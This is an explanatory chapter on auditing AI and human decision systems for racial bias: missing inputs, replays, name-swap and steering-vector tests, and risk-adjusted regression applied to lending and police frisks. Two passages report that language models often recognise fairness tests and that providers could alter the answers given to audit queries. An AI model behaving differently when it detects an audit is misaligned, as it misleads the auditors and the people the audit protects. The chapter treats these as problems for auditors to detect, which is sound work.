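An AI system's input may nominally exist for everyone but be much more complete for one group, just as witness statements may be more common in white people's cases. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) study this problem in government data in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. In the United States, agencies often hold medical records for people on public insurance such as Medicaid, but not for people with private insurance. A zero in the column for mental-health treatment can mean that someone had no treatment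 or that a private insurer paid for it.

The auditor's approach should depend on whether the system itself used the incomplete data or only the log contains them. Suppose there are 1,000 Black families and 1,000 white families. Public insurance covers 600 of the Black families and 300 of the white families, and the rest have private insurance. In each group, 200 families have had mental-health treatment, and the treatment rate is the same under both types of insurance. County records include all treatment under public insurance but only a quarter of treatment under private insurance, so they show treatment for 140 Black families and 95 white families. A system flags every family shown as treated in the data it uses.

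| | System used the county records | System used complete records, but the log has only the county's |
|---|---|---|
| Black families flagged | 140 | 200 |
| White families flagged | 95 | 200 |
| Raw gap | 4.5 points | 0 |
| Adjusted gap, comparing families with the same county record | 0 | −4.1 points |

In the first case, the treatment missing from the county records is information the system never had, like anything the officer saw but left out of the report. The auditor can explain every decision without it. The disparity is still real, because the system flagged 70 percent of the Black families who had been treated and 47.5 percent of the white families who had.

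In the second case, the missing treatment is an unlogged input. The system flagged equal numbers of Black and white families, but among families with no treatment in the log it flagged 7 percent of Black families and 11.6 percent of white ones. An auditor would wrongly infer that it was harsher on white families. The analyst makes the same mistake when witness statements are missing more often for one race.

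Incomplete inputs also affect how a model learns. In the linear models that Akpinar and colleagues analyze, the model gives less weight to the incomplete input and more to inputs correlated with it. In most of their experiments, the system then selected fewer people from the group with less complete records, although they show mathematically that the opposite can happen.

They also tested this on birth records from a US county, using a model that predicts whether child protective services will remove a newborn from the family within three years. When they set the behavioral-health inputs to zero for families not on Medicaid, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10 percent more often. Some of the added burden fell on Black families, who were more likely to be on Medicaid. The original data were probably already incomplete for privately insured families, so the experiment may understate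 the effect.

Deleting the incomplete input proved to be an unreliable remedy. Removing the behavioral-health inputs reversed the disparity between families on Medicaid and other families, but the model selected Black families considerably more often when it flagged less than about 7 percent of all families. Akpinar and colleagues' correction reduced the disparities in tests on the COMPAS data. It requires an estimate of how often each group's records are missing, which is hard to get when a missing record looks like a true zero.

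Credit files may have a similar problem. A lender's model cannot use a good payment history that never reached the credit bureau. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, links the credit reports of 50 million people to property and lender records. It argues that helping disadvantaged borrowers show how creditworthy they are would make lending more efficient and more equitable.

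In the mortgage study, minority applicants were more likely to have no software recommendation, and lenders usually denied applications without one. Including those applications raised the raw Black–white gap in denial rates from about 9 to nearly 12 percentage points. The adjusted gaps were similar with and without them, which suggests that leaving them out did not distort the main comparison. An auditor can check any log for racial differences in missing data by counting the blanks and zeros in each column by race, then finding out which source supplied the column for whom.

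## Recover the missing inputs or run the model again

An auditor with access to a model can run it again on the same case, with the same inputs or with one changed. An analyst of prosecutors usually can't do this, because a prosecutor decides a real case once and would remember it the second time. Rerunning the model can show whether the recovered inputs explain the logged decisions and whether the model responds to signals of race. If the auditor can't recover the inputs for every case, a random sample of cases may be enough.

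### Replay the logged decisions

In a replay, the auditor runs the logged cases through the system again and compares the new outputs with the logged ones:

1. Obtain every input as it stood when the system made the decision, from archived requests instead of databases that the organization has updated since.
2. Obtain the version of the model that made the decisions, with the code that prepares its inputs.
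3. Obtain the threshold that applied on each date.
4. Run the cases and compare scores as well as decisions, because two different scores can fall on the same side of a threshold.
5. Sort the mismatches by date, race and type of case.

Old versions of a model can be hard to get. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the fairness of the model used by Upstart, an online lender. In September 2022 the firm described an alternative that would probably have been less discriminatory, but Upstart had updated its own model before the firm finished its analyses. So the firm recommended that Upstart apply the same tests to its current and future models.

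Suppose the invented lender hands over its software but not the applicants' reserves, and the software treats blank reserves as ample. The replay approves everyone in the high credit band and matches 2,590 of the 3,000 logged decisions, or 86 percent. The 410 mismatches are exactly the denials that depended on reserves. The replay also gives a raw gap of 15 percentage points instead of 17, because the mismatch rate is 15 percent for Black applicants and 13 percent for white applicants.

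With the reserves added, the replay matches every decision. The auditor can then change one input at a time to see how much it contributes to the raw gap.

A perfect match shows that the recovered inputs are enough to produce the logged outputs, but not that they were accurate or that the lender was right to use them. The auditor should also check that the software isn't fetching an input by itself, for example by using the applicant's ID number to look up a credit file.

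Randomness can cause a mismatch even when no input is missing, and it is harder to rule out with language models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set their models to choose the most probable output every time, but two of the services they used still introduced randomness they couldn't control. An auditor should therefore run some cases twice before the replay. If 4 percent of identical requests get different answers, a mismatch rate of 4 percent is no evidence of a missing input.

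A vendor's objections can help an auditor work out which inputs to request. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that when Northpointe replied to ProPublica, it named risk factors that COMPAS considered but the published data lacked, including a defendant's arrest rate and age at first adjudication.

Running a large model on every case can also be expensive. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing cases as the audit proceeds. They train two small models to fit all the answers so far, one with the largest possible disparity and the other with the smallest, then query the cases where the two models' predictions differ most. On a hate-speech classifier with a planted disparity in accuracy between groups, the method estimated that disparity to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956.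 For a commercial language model that predicted people's occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748.

### What happens when the data are incomplete

Missing inputs don't affect the raw gap in logged outputs. But if an auditor runs the model again on incomplete inputs, the new outputs can be wrong, and so can the raw gap calculated from them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated this and several other kinds of restricted access. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health coverage among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They then measured racial disparities in complete audit data, degraded the data, and counted how often the new estimates stayed inside the original 95 percent interval.

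| What the auditor receives | Mild loss | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals with random noise for privacy, all cases | 95% (privacy setting ε = 0.10) | 40% (ε = 0.01) |
| The same totals from 1,000 cases | 18% (ε = 0.10) | 4% (ε = 0.01) |
| Records and access to the model, fewer cases | 68% (30% of cases) | 22% (3% of cases) |
| Records and access to the model, fewer inputs | 60% (1 of 18 missing) | 15% (12 of 18 missing) |
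| Records and access to the model, blanks in one group's main inputs | 72% (1% blank) | 6% (20% blank) |
| Records without the model, fewer cases | 69% (30% of cases) | 23% (3% of cases) |
| Records without the model, fewer inputs | 25% (1 of 18 missing) | 17% (12 of 18 missing) |
| Records without the model, blanks in one group's main inputs | 25% (1% blank) | 21% (20% blank) |
| Artificial records generated to resemble the real ones | 9% (best generator) | 4% (worst generator) |

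The percentages are averages over both datasets, low and high disparity, and three measures of disparity. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. In the rows without the model, the auditor knew the model's type and trained a copy.

Estimates outside the interval can still support the right conclusion, but some did not. When the true difference was 7 percentage points, the estimate showed the wrong group as disadvantaged in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and in 25 percent of samples of 500.

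Noisy totals worked well when they covered many people. Synthetic records, which some organizations offer in place of real ones to protect privacy, did worst, and one type of generator made every model look fair. An auditor offered synthetic records should instead ask for noisy totals of the real decisions by race.

The results for missing inputs are harder to apply. Zaccour and colleagues write that removing most inputs doesn't affect the estimates as long as the important inputs remain. But when only the six least important of the 18 inputs were missing, an average of 26 percent of estimates stayed inside the interval.

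They also found that missing inputs made large disparities look smaller, probably in part because of how they created those disparities. They assigned 95 percent of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and everyone else to the other group. Because they based the groups on the original predictions, almost any error in the new predictions would shrink the gap. In a real audit, missing inputs could widen or narrow the gap.

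### Recover the inputs for a random sample

An auditor can learn more about the direct effect of race from a few hundred complete files than from thousands of incomplete ones. The auditor selects cases at random from the log, the organization retrieves their missing inputs, and the auditor uses those inputs to estimate the bias in the adjusted gap. This method also works for prosecutors' decisions if someone will release a few hundred police reports.

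The invented lender denied everyone in the low credit band, so the auditor needs files only from the high band. Suppose the auditor selects 200 Black and 200 white applicants from that band. Their files show low reserves for 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white applicants. The lender denied all 100 applicants with low reserves and approved the other 300.

In this sample, low reserves always lead to denial and are 10 percentage points more common among Black applicants. The bias formula gives an estimated bias of 10 points in the high band, or 6 points across all applicants. Subtracting those 6 points from the adjusted gap, which is also 6 points, leaves an estimated direct effect of zero.

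The standard error of the bias is 2.6 points, so the 95 percent interval for the direct effect runs from about −5 to 5 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many files.

The auditor can get a much more precise answer by looking for exceptions to the rule that the lender denies people with low reserves and approves the rest. All 400 decisions fit this rule. If more than 1.5 percent of the decisions for either racial group in the high band broke it, a sample of 200 from that group would contain an exception at least 95 percent of the time. Race can therefore make very little difference in that band. This method works only when decisions follow a fixed rule, so an auditor of prosecutors or loan officers usually has to rely on the subtraction and a larger sample.

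The auditor, not the organization, should select the cases, and should do so after receiving the log. Lost files can undo the benefit of random selection. Suppose the lender could find only 180 of the 200 Black applicants' files, and 54 of them showed low reserves. The share of the full sample with low reserves could be anywhere from 27 percent, if none of the 20 applicants with lost files had low reserves, to 37 percent, if all of them did.

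### Change only the signal of race

A race-swap test runs two versions of the same application that differ only in a signal of race, such as the applicant's name. The auditor observes the system's output for both versions, Y(b) and Y(w), and the average difference between them is the direct effect of that signal. An unlogged input can't bias the comparison, because both versions contain the same value of it or both lack it. But the result may not apply to real applications if the test applications are much simpler.

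The test does not measure disparities that arise through other inputs. The invented lender would pass because its rule doesn't use race, yet it denies Black applicants 17 percentage points more often. In a real case, Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that the inputs to Upstart's model acted as close proxies for protected characteristics such as race, but did find lower approval rates for Black applicants.

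Swapping names has mostly produced small differences in recent language models' decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on whether to call a candidate for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 later models either showed no significant difference or favored typically Black names, by as much as 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models it tested dates from before 2024.

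Many decisions can change even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two versions in 3,643 pairs, about 15 percent of the total. The published gap implies that roughly 2,180 of those favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Some of these changes may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. An auditor can check this by also swapping one white name for another.

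Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In side-by-side rankings, a candidate's position on the list mattered at least about as much as race or gender.

The models also often detected the test. When applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as tied every time, and when asked the purpose of the request, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, only 2 percent of the models' answers mentioned such a test. Identical pairs are therefore poor evidence of how a model ranks real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their results as a certificate of fairness, partly because names were the only signal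 they changed.

The choice of cue can change the result. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues added several cues at once, including names and memberships, to 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, but racial differences were less consistent. In a check of whether the models noticed the cues, they almost always identified the Black versions as Black but identified the white versions as white only 8 percent of the time. For most of the rest, they answered that they couldn't tell, so the test may have compared Black applicants with applicants of unspecified race.

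The mortgage test in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disparity a name swap can miss. The researchers took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each with the details of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and neither version stated the applicant's race. Three of the four language models denied the original version more often. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most favored Black names in the hiring test, denied more applications from Black neighborhoods in all five states. It also had the largest gap, 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York.

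The two results can both be true, because the tasks differ and a neighborhood's racial makeup is not the same as a person's race. The mortgage prompt was also unusually explicit, since it stated the percentage of minority residents. Still, an auditor who had tested Llama-3.1-8B only with names would not have expected it to disadvantage Black neighborhoods. Telling the models to ignore neighborhood demographics did not reliably reduce the gaps. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but tended to list more reasons for denial when the applicant lived in a minority neighborhood.

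### A model can fail the test without biased training data

A swap test can establish that a model responds to race or gender, but not why. A common explanation is that the model learned from prejudiced past decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove that a model can also fail because it lacks a relevant input, even if it learned from unbiased labels. For a linear model, the result of the test is

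Σ (average change in a feature when the signal is swapped) × (weight of that feature in the model)

If a missing input is related to race, the model may give weight to features that reveal race, because they help predict the missing input.

Suppose the invented lender replaces its rule with a model trained on accurate repayment records. The model's inputs include applicants' names, which reliably indicate race in this example, but not their reserves. As in an earlier example, 40 percent of high-band applicants with low reserves default, compared with 5 percent of those with ample reserves. Low reserves are still more common among Black applicants, at 30 percent compared with 20 percent.

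| High-band applicant | Calculation | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% | 15.5% |
| White name | 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% | 12.0% |

Changing the name from white to Black raises the predicted risk by 3.5 percentage points. That is the 35-point effect of reserves multiplied by their 10-point imbalance, the same product as in the formula for omitted-variable bias. Here, however, the audit is correct that the model predicts different risks for two applicants with identical finances because of their names. The system uses race because it never had information on reserves.

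Isley and colleagues found signs of this with gender in 1,112 applications to a master's program. They trained a model to predict admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, from numerical summaries of the application texts. Changing gender signals from female to male lowered the predicted score by 0.64 points, plus or minus 0.56. The difference almost disappeared when they gave the model a broader set of features. The officers' own scores showed no significant gender gap after adjustment for 396 criteria relevant to admission. Missing information therefore seems a better explanation than biased officers, although the original effect was only slightly larger than its margin of error.

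They suggest that the same could explain why a well-known hiring model at Amazon penalized résumés containing the word "women's". The model may have lacked job-relevant information that was correlated with gender, though most accounts instead blame biased hiring decisions in the training data.

The cause matters when someone tries to fix the model. Averaging its predictions for the male and female versions guarantees a perfect test result, but in the admissions data this selected fewer women and a weaker class than a model based on the 396 criteria. An auditor who suspects a missing input should ask the developer to add it, retrain the model and repeat the test.

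### Change race inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can alter its representation of race without changing the text. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates texts associated with Black writers from those associated with white writers. They remove whatever an application already contributes along that direction, then push the numbers by varying amounts toward either end. The test measures the slope, or how quickly the model's answer changes with the size of the push.

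In one experiment, four models read only a short statement and decided whether to convict the defendant. The table gives the effect on conviction rates in percentage points. Positive figures mean harsher treatment associated with Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect changed in the text | Race stated in the text | Internal change, based on dialect | Internal change, based on writing about racial identity |
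|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

When the text stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often. Changing only the dialect had small effects, while the internal changes always shifted results toward harsher treatment. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that tests that change the text can miss a dependence on race and that internal tests are more consistent.

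The internal results agree on the direction of the effect, but for Saul-7B one is four times as large as the other. They also don't measure gaps between real defendants. The 19.7 is a slope for an artificial change that actual statements may never produce, and a direction derived from dialect may also capture formality or education. An internal test is a good way to find models that need closer study, but to estimate how a system treats applicants, an auditor should still change the signals applicants actually send.

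### Providers that answer auditors differently

All of these tests depend on the auditor examining the same system that customers use. A provider that recognizes an auditor's queries could answer them more fairly than customers' queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the ads those searches would return.

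Altering very few answers can change the result of a small audit. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number needed to hide a gap is the gap multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, altering two answers can hide a gap of 1 percentage point.

The auditor can include check queries whose correct answers are known, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If 20 of the 400 queries are checks and the provider can't recognize them, an auditor has about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one altered answer when the provider alters two. The chance rises to 64 percent when the provider alters 20.

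Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the provider commit to answers for a much larger set of cases, and that the auditor use encryption to read some of them without revealing which. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to change many more of them to hide the same gap, and the checks are more likely to catch it.

Other defenses use statistics to tolerate some dishonest answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that is guaranteed to remain accurate only if the chance that the provider corrupts any part of an answer is below one-half.

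A replay can also expose a provider that substitutes a fairer model, because the system made the logged decisions before the audit began. The substitute will fail to reproduce some of those decisions unless the provider also alters the log. The auditor can check the log by asking a random sample of applicants for their decision letters.

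## Decide which inputs the comparison should hold fixed

An auditor who recovers every input and reproduces every logged decision still has to choose which inputs to hold fixed. Comparing people with identical inputs gives a gap of zero for any fixed, race-blind rule, even one that denies loans to everyone who attended a historically Black college. That comparison is right for measuring the direct effect of race, but to measure the unjustified gap, the auditor has to hold fixed only what justifies the decision.

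### Included-variable bias

Included-variable bias is the error that arises when an estimate of the unjustified gap holds fixed a factor that does not justify the decision. Jung and colleagues take the term from Ian Ayres, who explained it with the Duke Power case. Ayres pointed out that a regression controlling for high school diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged.

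Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a small model. Half of the employees are Black and half are white, and experience has the same distribution in both groups. The company promotes only people with a diploma, and an employee with a diploma has a chance of promotion equal to the share of colleagues with less experience. If ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma, then

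- the gap between employees with the same experience and the same diploma status is 0
- the gap between employees with the same experience is ρ / 2

If 30 percent of Black employees and 70 percent of white employees have a diploma, ρ is −0.4, and the company promotes Black employees 20 percentage points less often than equally experienced white employees. A regression that includes the diploma reproduces the company's rule exactly but shows none of this gap.

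Leaving out the diploma solves the problem only if the diploma doesn't help predict job performance. Most inputs are partly useful. A zip code may help predict an applicant's ability to repay and also be strongly associated with the applicant's race. The estimate may have omitted-variable bias if the auditor leaves the zip code out, and included-variable bias if the auditor includes it. Ayres suggested including such factors but capping their influence at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues object that the right cap is hard to determine.

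### Risk-adjusted regression

Their own solution, risk-adjusted regression, lets each factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on. For a lender, that outcome might be default. The auditor first estimates each applicant's risk from everything recorded about the applicant, x, usually including race:

R = Pr(default if approved | x, race)

The second step is a regression of the decision on race and that one number:

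Pr(denied) = β₀ + β₁ × Black + β₂ × R

The coefficient β₁ estimates how much more often the lender denies Black applicants than white applicants who are equally likely to default. In the third step, the auditor tests how far errors in R could change β₁. The 2019 paper uses a logistic regression for the second step and reports odds, while the newer paper uses the linear form shown here. In either regression, the auditor can replace the straight-line term for risk with bands or a curve, which matters if the decision depends on a cutoff.

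The invented lender's high credit band shows what the method adds. There, the rule denies everyone with low reserves. Suppose that default depends on how long applicants have held their jobs, which the rule ignores, and that reserves make no difference among applicants who have held their jobs equally long. People in new jobs tend to have less saved, so low reserves are a rough sign of risk.

| High-band applicants | Default rate | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap |
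|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two years in the job | 20% | 120 of 300 (40%) | 182 of 520 (35%) | 5 points |
| Two years or more | 5% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 78 of 780 (10%) | 5 points |
| All | | 150 of 500 (30%) | 260 of 1,300 (20%) | 10 points |

Comparing everyone in the band gives a gap of 10 points, which is too high because a larger share of the Black applicants are in new jobs and therefore riskier. Comparing only people with the same savings gives a gap of zero, which is too low. Among applicants of equal risk, the gap is 5 points because the rule relies on savings where it could have used time in the job.

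### Predictors of risk can differ from the system's inputs

To measure the unjustified gap in this example, the auditor needs the length of employment, which the lender's rule never used, but not reserves, which determined every denial in the band. An input can therefore matter for the direct effect but not for the unjustified gap, or vice versa.

Estimating risk from only the system's own inputs can bring back the error that the method is meant to avoid. Suppose the auditor has repayment records for all 1,800 people in the high band but estimates risk from reserves alone. The estimate is 16 percent for those with low reserves and 11 percent for the rest, so comparing people at equal estimated risk means comparing people in the same reserves group. The rule denies everyone with low reserves and approves everyone else, so this comparison shows no racial gap. An auditor should look for good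 predictors of risk outside the system's inputs, such as later credit reports or employment records.

Race itself may be one of those predictors. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. A model without race or ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Among Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15 percent, close to 2 percent had diabetes. If doctors screened only patients whose estimated risk exceeded 1.5 percent, they would miss nearly 14 percent of the Asian patients who could expect to benefit from screening.

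An auditor who includes race in the risk estimate may thus find an unjustified gap because the system is race-blind. The gap is a real disparity between people with equal needs, but in many settings the law forbids the obvious remedy of letting the system use race. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) add in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that including race can also hide a decision-maker's use of race to predict risk. Where the estimates made with and without race differ, the auditor should report both. They hardly differed in the police data these researchers analyzed.

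### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers may pat down, or frisk, someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. A frisk has an unusually clear aim, which is to find a weapon, and officers record on a form whether they found one.

The researchers trained a model on stops from 2008 and 2009 that led to a frisk. The model used the time, place, suspected crime, the person's demographics and the officer's stated reasons for the stop to predict whether officers would find a weapon. The researchers then estimated the chance of finding a weapon on each of the 1.2 million people stopped in 2010 and 2011, including those who weren't frisked. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

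| What the comparison holds fixed | Odds of a frisk for Black people, relative to white people | Odds for Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Every recorded factor | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If officers frisk 44 percent of white people at a given level of risk, doubled odds mean they frisk about 61 percent of Black people at the same risk. The disparity at equal risk is larger than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average risk, by the model's estimate, was 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for Black people and 1.7 percent for Hispanic people.

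Controlling for everything on the form hides most of this disparity. One of the reasons officers could give was "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Holding furtive movements fixed in a regression amounts to accepting them as a good reason for a frisk.

To check the method against a known answer, Jung and colleagues generated 10 million artificial stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race, much as in a race-blind system. The true odds at equal risk were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. On a sample of 100,000 of these stops, risk-adjusted regression came very close to both figures, while the regression that included every recorded factor showed almost no disparity.

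A single average can still hide differences between risk levels. In the real data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Whether one group fared worse overall depends on how the auditor weights the risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal rule that settles the choice. The weights don't change the direction of the comparison with white people, because officers frisked both Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every risk level.

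Grossman and colleagues repeated the exercise on 1.5 million stops in California in 2022. Police chose to search 20 percent of the Black people they stopped, 15 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. At most of the ten largest agencies, the gaps remained among people with the same estimated risk of carrying contraband. The researchers also looked for better policies, because a disparate-impact claim can succeed against a justified practice if an equally effective alternative would do less harm. At most of these agencies, a simple points rule could have found at least as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. An auditor of an AI system could test alternative rules in the same way.

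### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender learns whether someone repays only after approving the loan, and police learn whether someone has a weapon only by searching. The auditor has to estimate everyone's risk from the people with known outcomes. This is valid if, among people with the same recorded information, the decision is unrelated to the outcome:

r(1) ⫫ a | x, race

Here a is the decision, and r(1) is the outcome that would follow a frisk or an approval. The assumption fails if the decider used unrecorded signs of risk.

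It fails badly in an earlier version of the invented lender, in which 40 percent of high-band applicants with low reserves would default, compared with 5 percent of the others. The auditor sees repayment only for approved applicants, all of whom have ample reserves. If the log omits reserves, the auditor would assign a 5 percent risk to everyone in the band and report that the lender denies Black applicants 10 percentage points more often at equal risk. But if a 40 percent risk of default justifies a denial, none of that gap is unjustified.

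Recovering the reserves would not fully solve this, because a fixed rule that rejects everyone with low reserves leaves no outcomes from which to estimate their risk. The New York study benefited from officers' inconsistency, since they frisked more than 40 percent of even the people least likely to be armed. For an AI system, the auditor needs outcomes from cases approved under an earlier rule, at random, or by people who overrode the system. Overrides are the weakest source. Mortgage lenders approved about 40 percent of the applications that the software did not recommend, but they probably chose the better ones using information missing from the file.

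Jung and colleagues answer this objection with the third step, a sensitivity analysis. In the 2019 paper they suppose that an unrecorded yes-or-no factor can as much as triple the odds of a frisk and of finding a weapon, and that it may be more common in one racial group. Even then, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than equally risky white people. To justify the limit of three, the researchers deleted 20 of the recorded reasons for a stop from the artificial data, and the resulting range still contained the true disparity. The limit is therefore generous compared with what the form records, but something officers noticed and did not write down could be more important than anything on the form.

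The newer paper replaces these assumptions with one number, ε, the largest average error in the risk estimates that the auditor is prepared to consider:

(1/n) × Σ |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

The auditor then computes the largest and smallest disparities compatible with ε and with the weapons officers found. Jung and colleagues explain why Cinelli and Hazlett's method suits this problem poorly. It calculates how the result would change if the auditor added the true risk to a regression that already contains the estimate, but the auditor wants to replace the estimate. Adding and replacing give the same answer only if the estimate is unrelated to decisions after controlling for the true risk, which is unlikely when officers give too much weight to things like furtive movements.

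In a simulation of severe omissions, Jung and colleagues got an ε of 0.7 percentage points, a large error when the average risk is 1.7 percent. They also divided the city's precincts into three groups by the racial makeup of the people stopped. In the group where white people made up the smallest share of those stopped, an error of that size could mean that the true disparity runs in the opposite direction or is about ten times as large as the estimate. The citywide result was more robust.

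### Simpler tests that avoid estimating risk

An auditor with few inputs might consider the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which requires only race and the outcomes of approved cases. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have held Black applicants to a higher standard.

The test can wrongly indicate discrimination when a lender used one standard for everyone. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. If a bank approves everyone whose chance is above 90 percent, 99 percent of its Black borrowers and 95 percent of its white borrowers will repay. These rates differ because the two groups of applicants have different chances of repaying, even though the bank used the same threshold for both.

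Comparing error rates has the same weakness. Grossman and colleagues describe a judge who faces two groups of 100 defendants. Low-risk defendants have a 10 percent chance of violating the terms of release, and high-risk defendants have a 40 percent chance. The judge detains only the high-risk defendants, all 30 in the first group and all 40 in the second. Among people who would have complied, the judge releases 63 of 81 in the first group (78 percent) but 54 of 78 in the second (69 percent), even though the judge treats equally risky people identically. The criticism applies to ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates for COMPAS. It could also apply to the Paxlovid study's comparison of patients who would die without treatment, if doctors could not tell who those patients were.

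Grossman and colleagues cite one defender of error rates, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who regards unequal rates as a reason to investigate further. They reply that the raw gap already serves that purpose and is easier to understand.

### Outcomes that reflect discrimination

Risk-adjusted regression assumes that the recorded outcome is the right one. Suppose half of the people in each racial group have a 20 percent chance of committing a new crime and half have a 40 percent chance. Police arrest half of the Black offenders and a quarter of the white ones. An AI system flags anyone whose chance of a new arrest is at least 10 percent.

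| Chance of a new crime | Black people's chance of arrest | White people's chance of arrest | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% | Black people only |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | Everyone |

An auditor who defines risk as the chance of arrest can compare the two groups only at a 10 percent risk, where the system flags everyone, and will find no gap. But among people equally likely to commit a crime, the system flags Black people 50 percentage points more often on average. More arrest data would not reveal this gap. The newer sensitivity analysis, as Jung and colleagues set it up, would not reveal it either, because it requires the true risks to agree with the recorded outcomes.

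The best protection is to use an outcome that the people under audit did not produce. A weapon in someone's pocket is a better measure than an arrest, and a missed payment is better than a loan officer's rating, though even missed payments can reflect unequal loan terms. In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that analysts must define and measure the target of prediction carefully, and that mathematical fairness criteria generally cannot repair a badly chosen target.

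### Disputes over the aim

Even a perfectly measured outcome may not be the only legitimate reason for a decision. A police department might argue that frisking low-risk people deters crime in some neighborhoods, or that a gun near a school matters more than a gun elsewhere. Jung and colleagues respond by adding the disputed factor to the second regression:

Pr(denied or frisked) = β₀ + β₁ × Black + β₂ × R + β₃ × (disputed factor)

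For New York they also adjusted for the precinct and the type of location, and the last row of the table of odds gives the result. They warn that this can bring back included-variable bias, since location may be only partly relevant to the aim. The auditor should therefore add a factor only when someone has given a specific reason for it, and should report the results with and without it. If the gap remains with the factor included, as it did for Black pedestrians, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the reason is good.

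Sometimes no single outcome is enough to judge decisions by. In college admissions, for example, Grossman and colleagues say it is unclear what a successful decision would be. In other cases, the aims conflict. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 10,000 people, half of them Black and half white, where Black residents tend to live farther away. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 more appearances and gives Black residents about 30 percent of the rides. Giving them half of the rides produces 710 more appearances. The researchers see no single correct choice between these policies, and an audit can't settle the choice by calling the first policy's disparity justified.

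### When merit reflects where people live

Risk-adjusted regression accepts any advantage that predicts the outcome, including the advantage of having grown up or found work in a prosperous area. A recent protocol takes the opposite position. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, propose six steps for auditing decisions about people in different places:

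1. Declare which features make people comparable, and remove the part of each feature that location explains.
2. Declare how much a fair system's decisions may vary from place to place.
3. Estimate the racial makeup of each place and the effect of location on the features, without looking at the decisions.
4. Estimate the disparity between comparable people, with its uncertainty.
5. Simulate fair decisions for the same population, and compare the observed disparity with the results.
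6. Report the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

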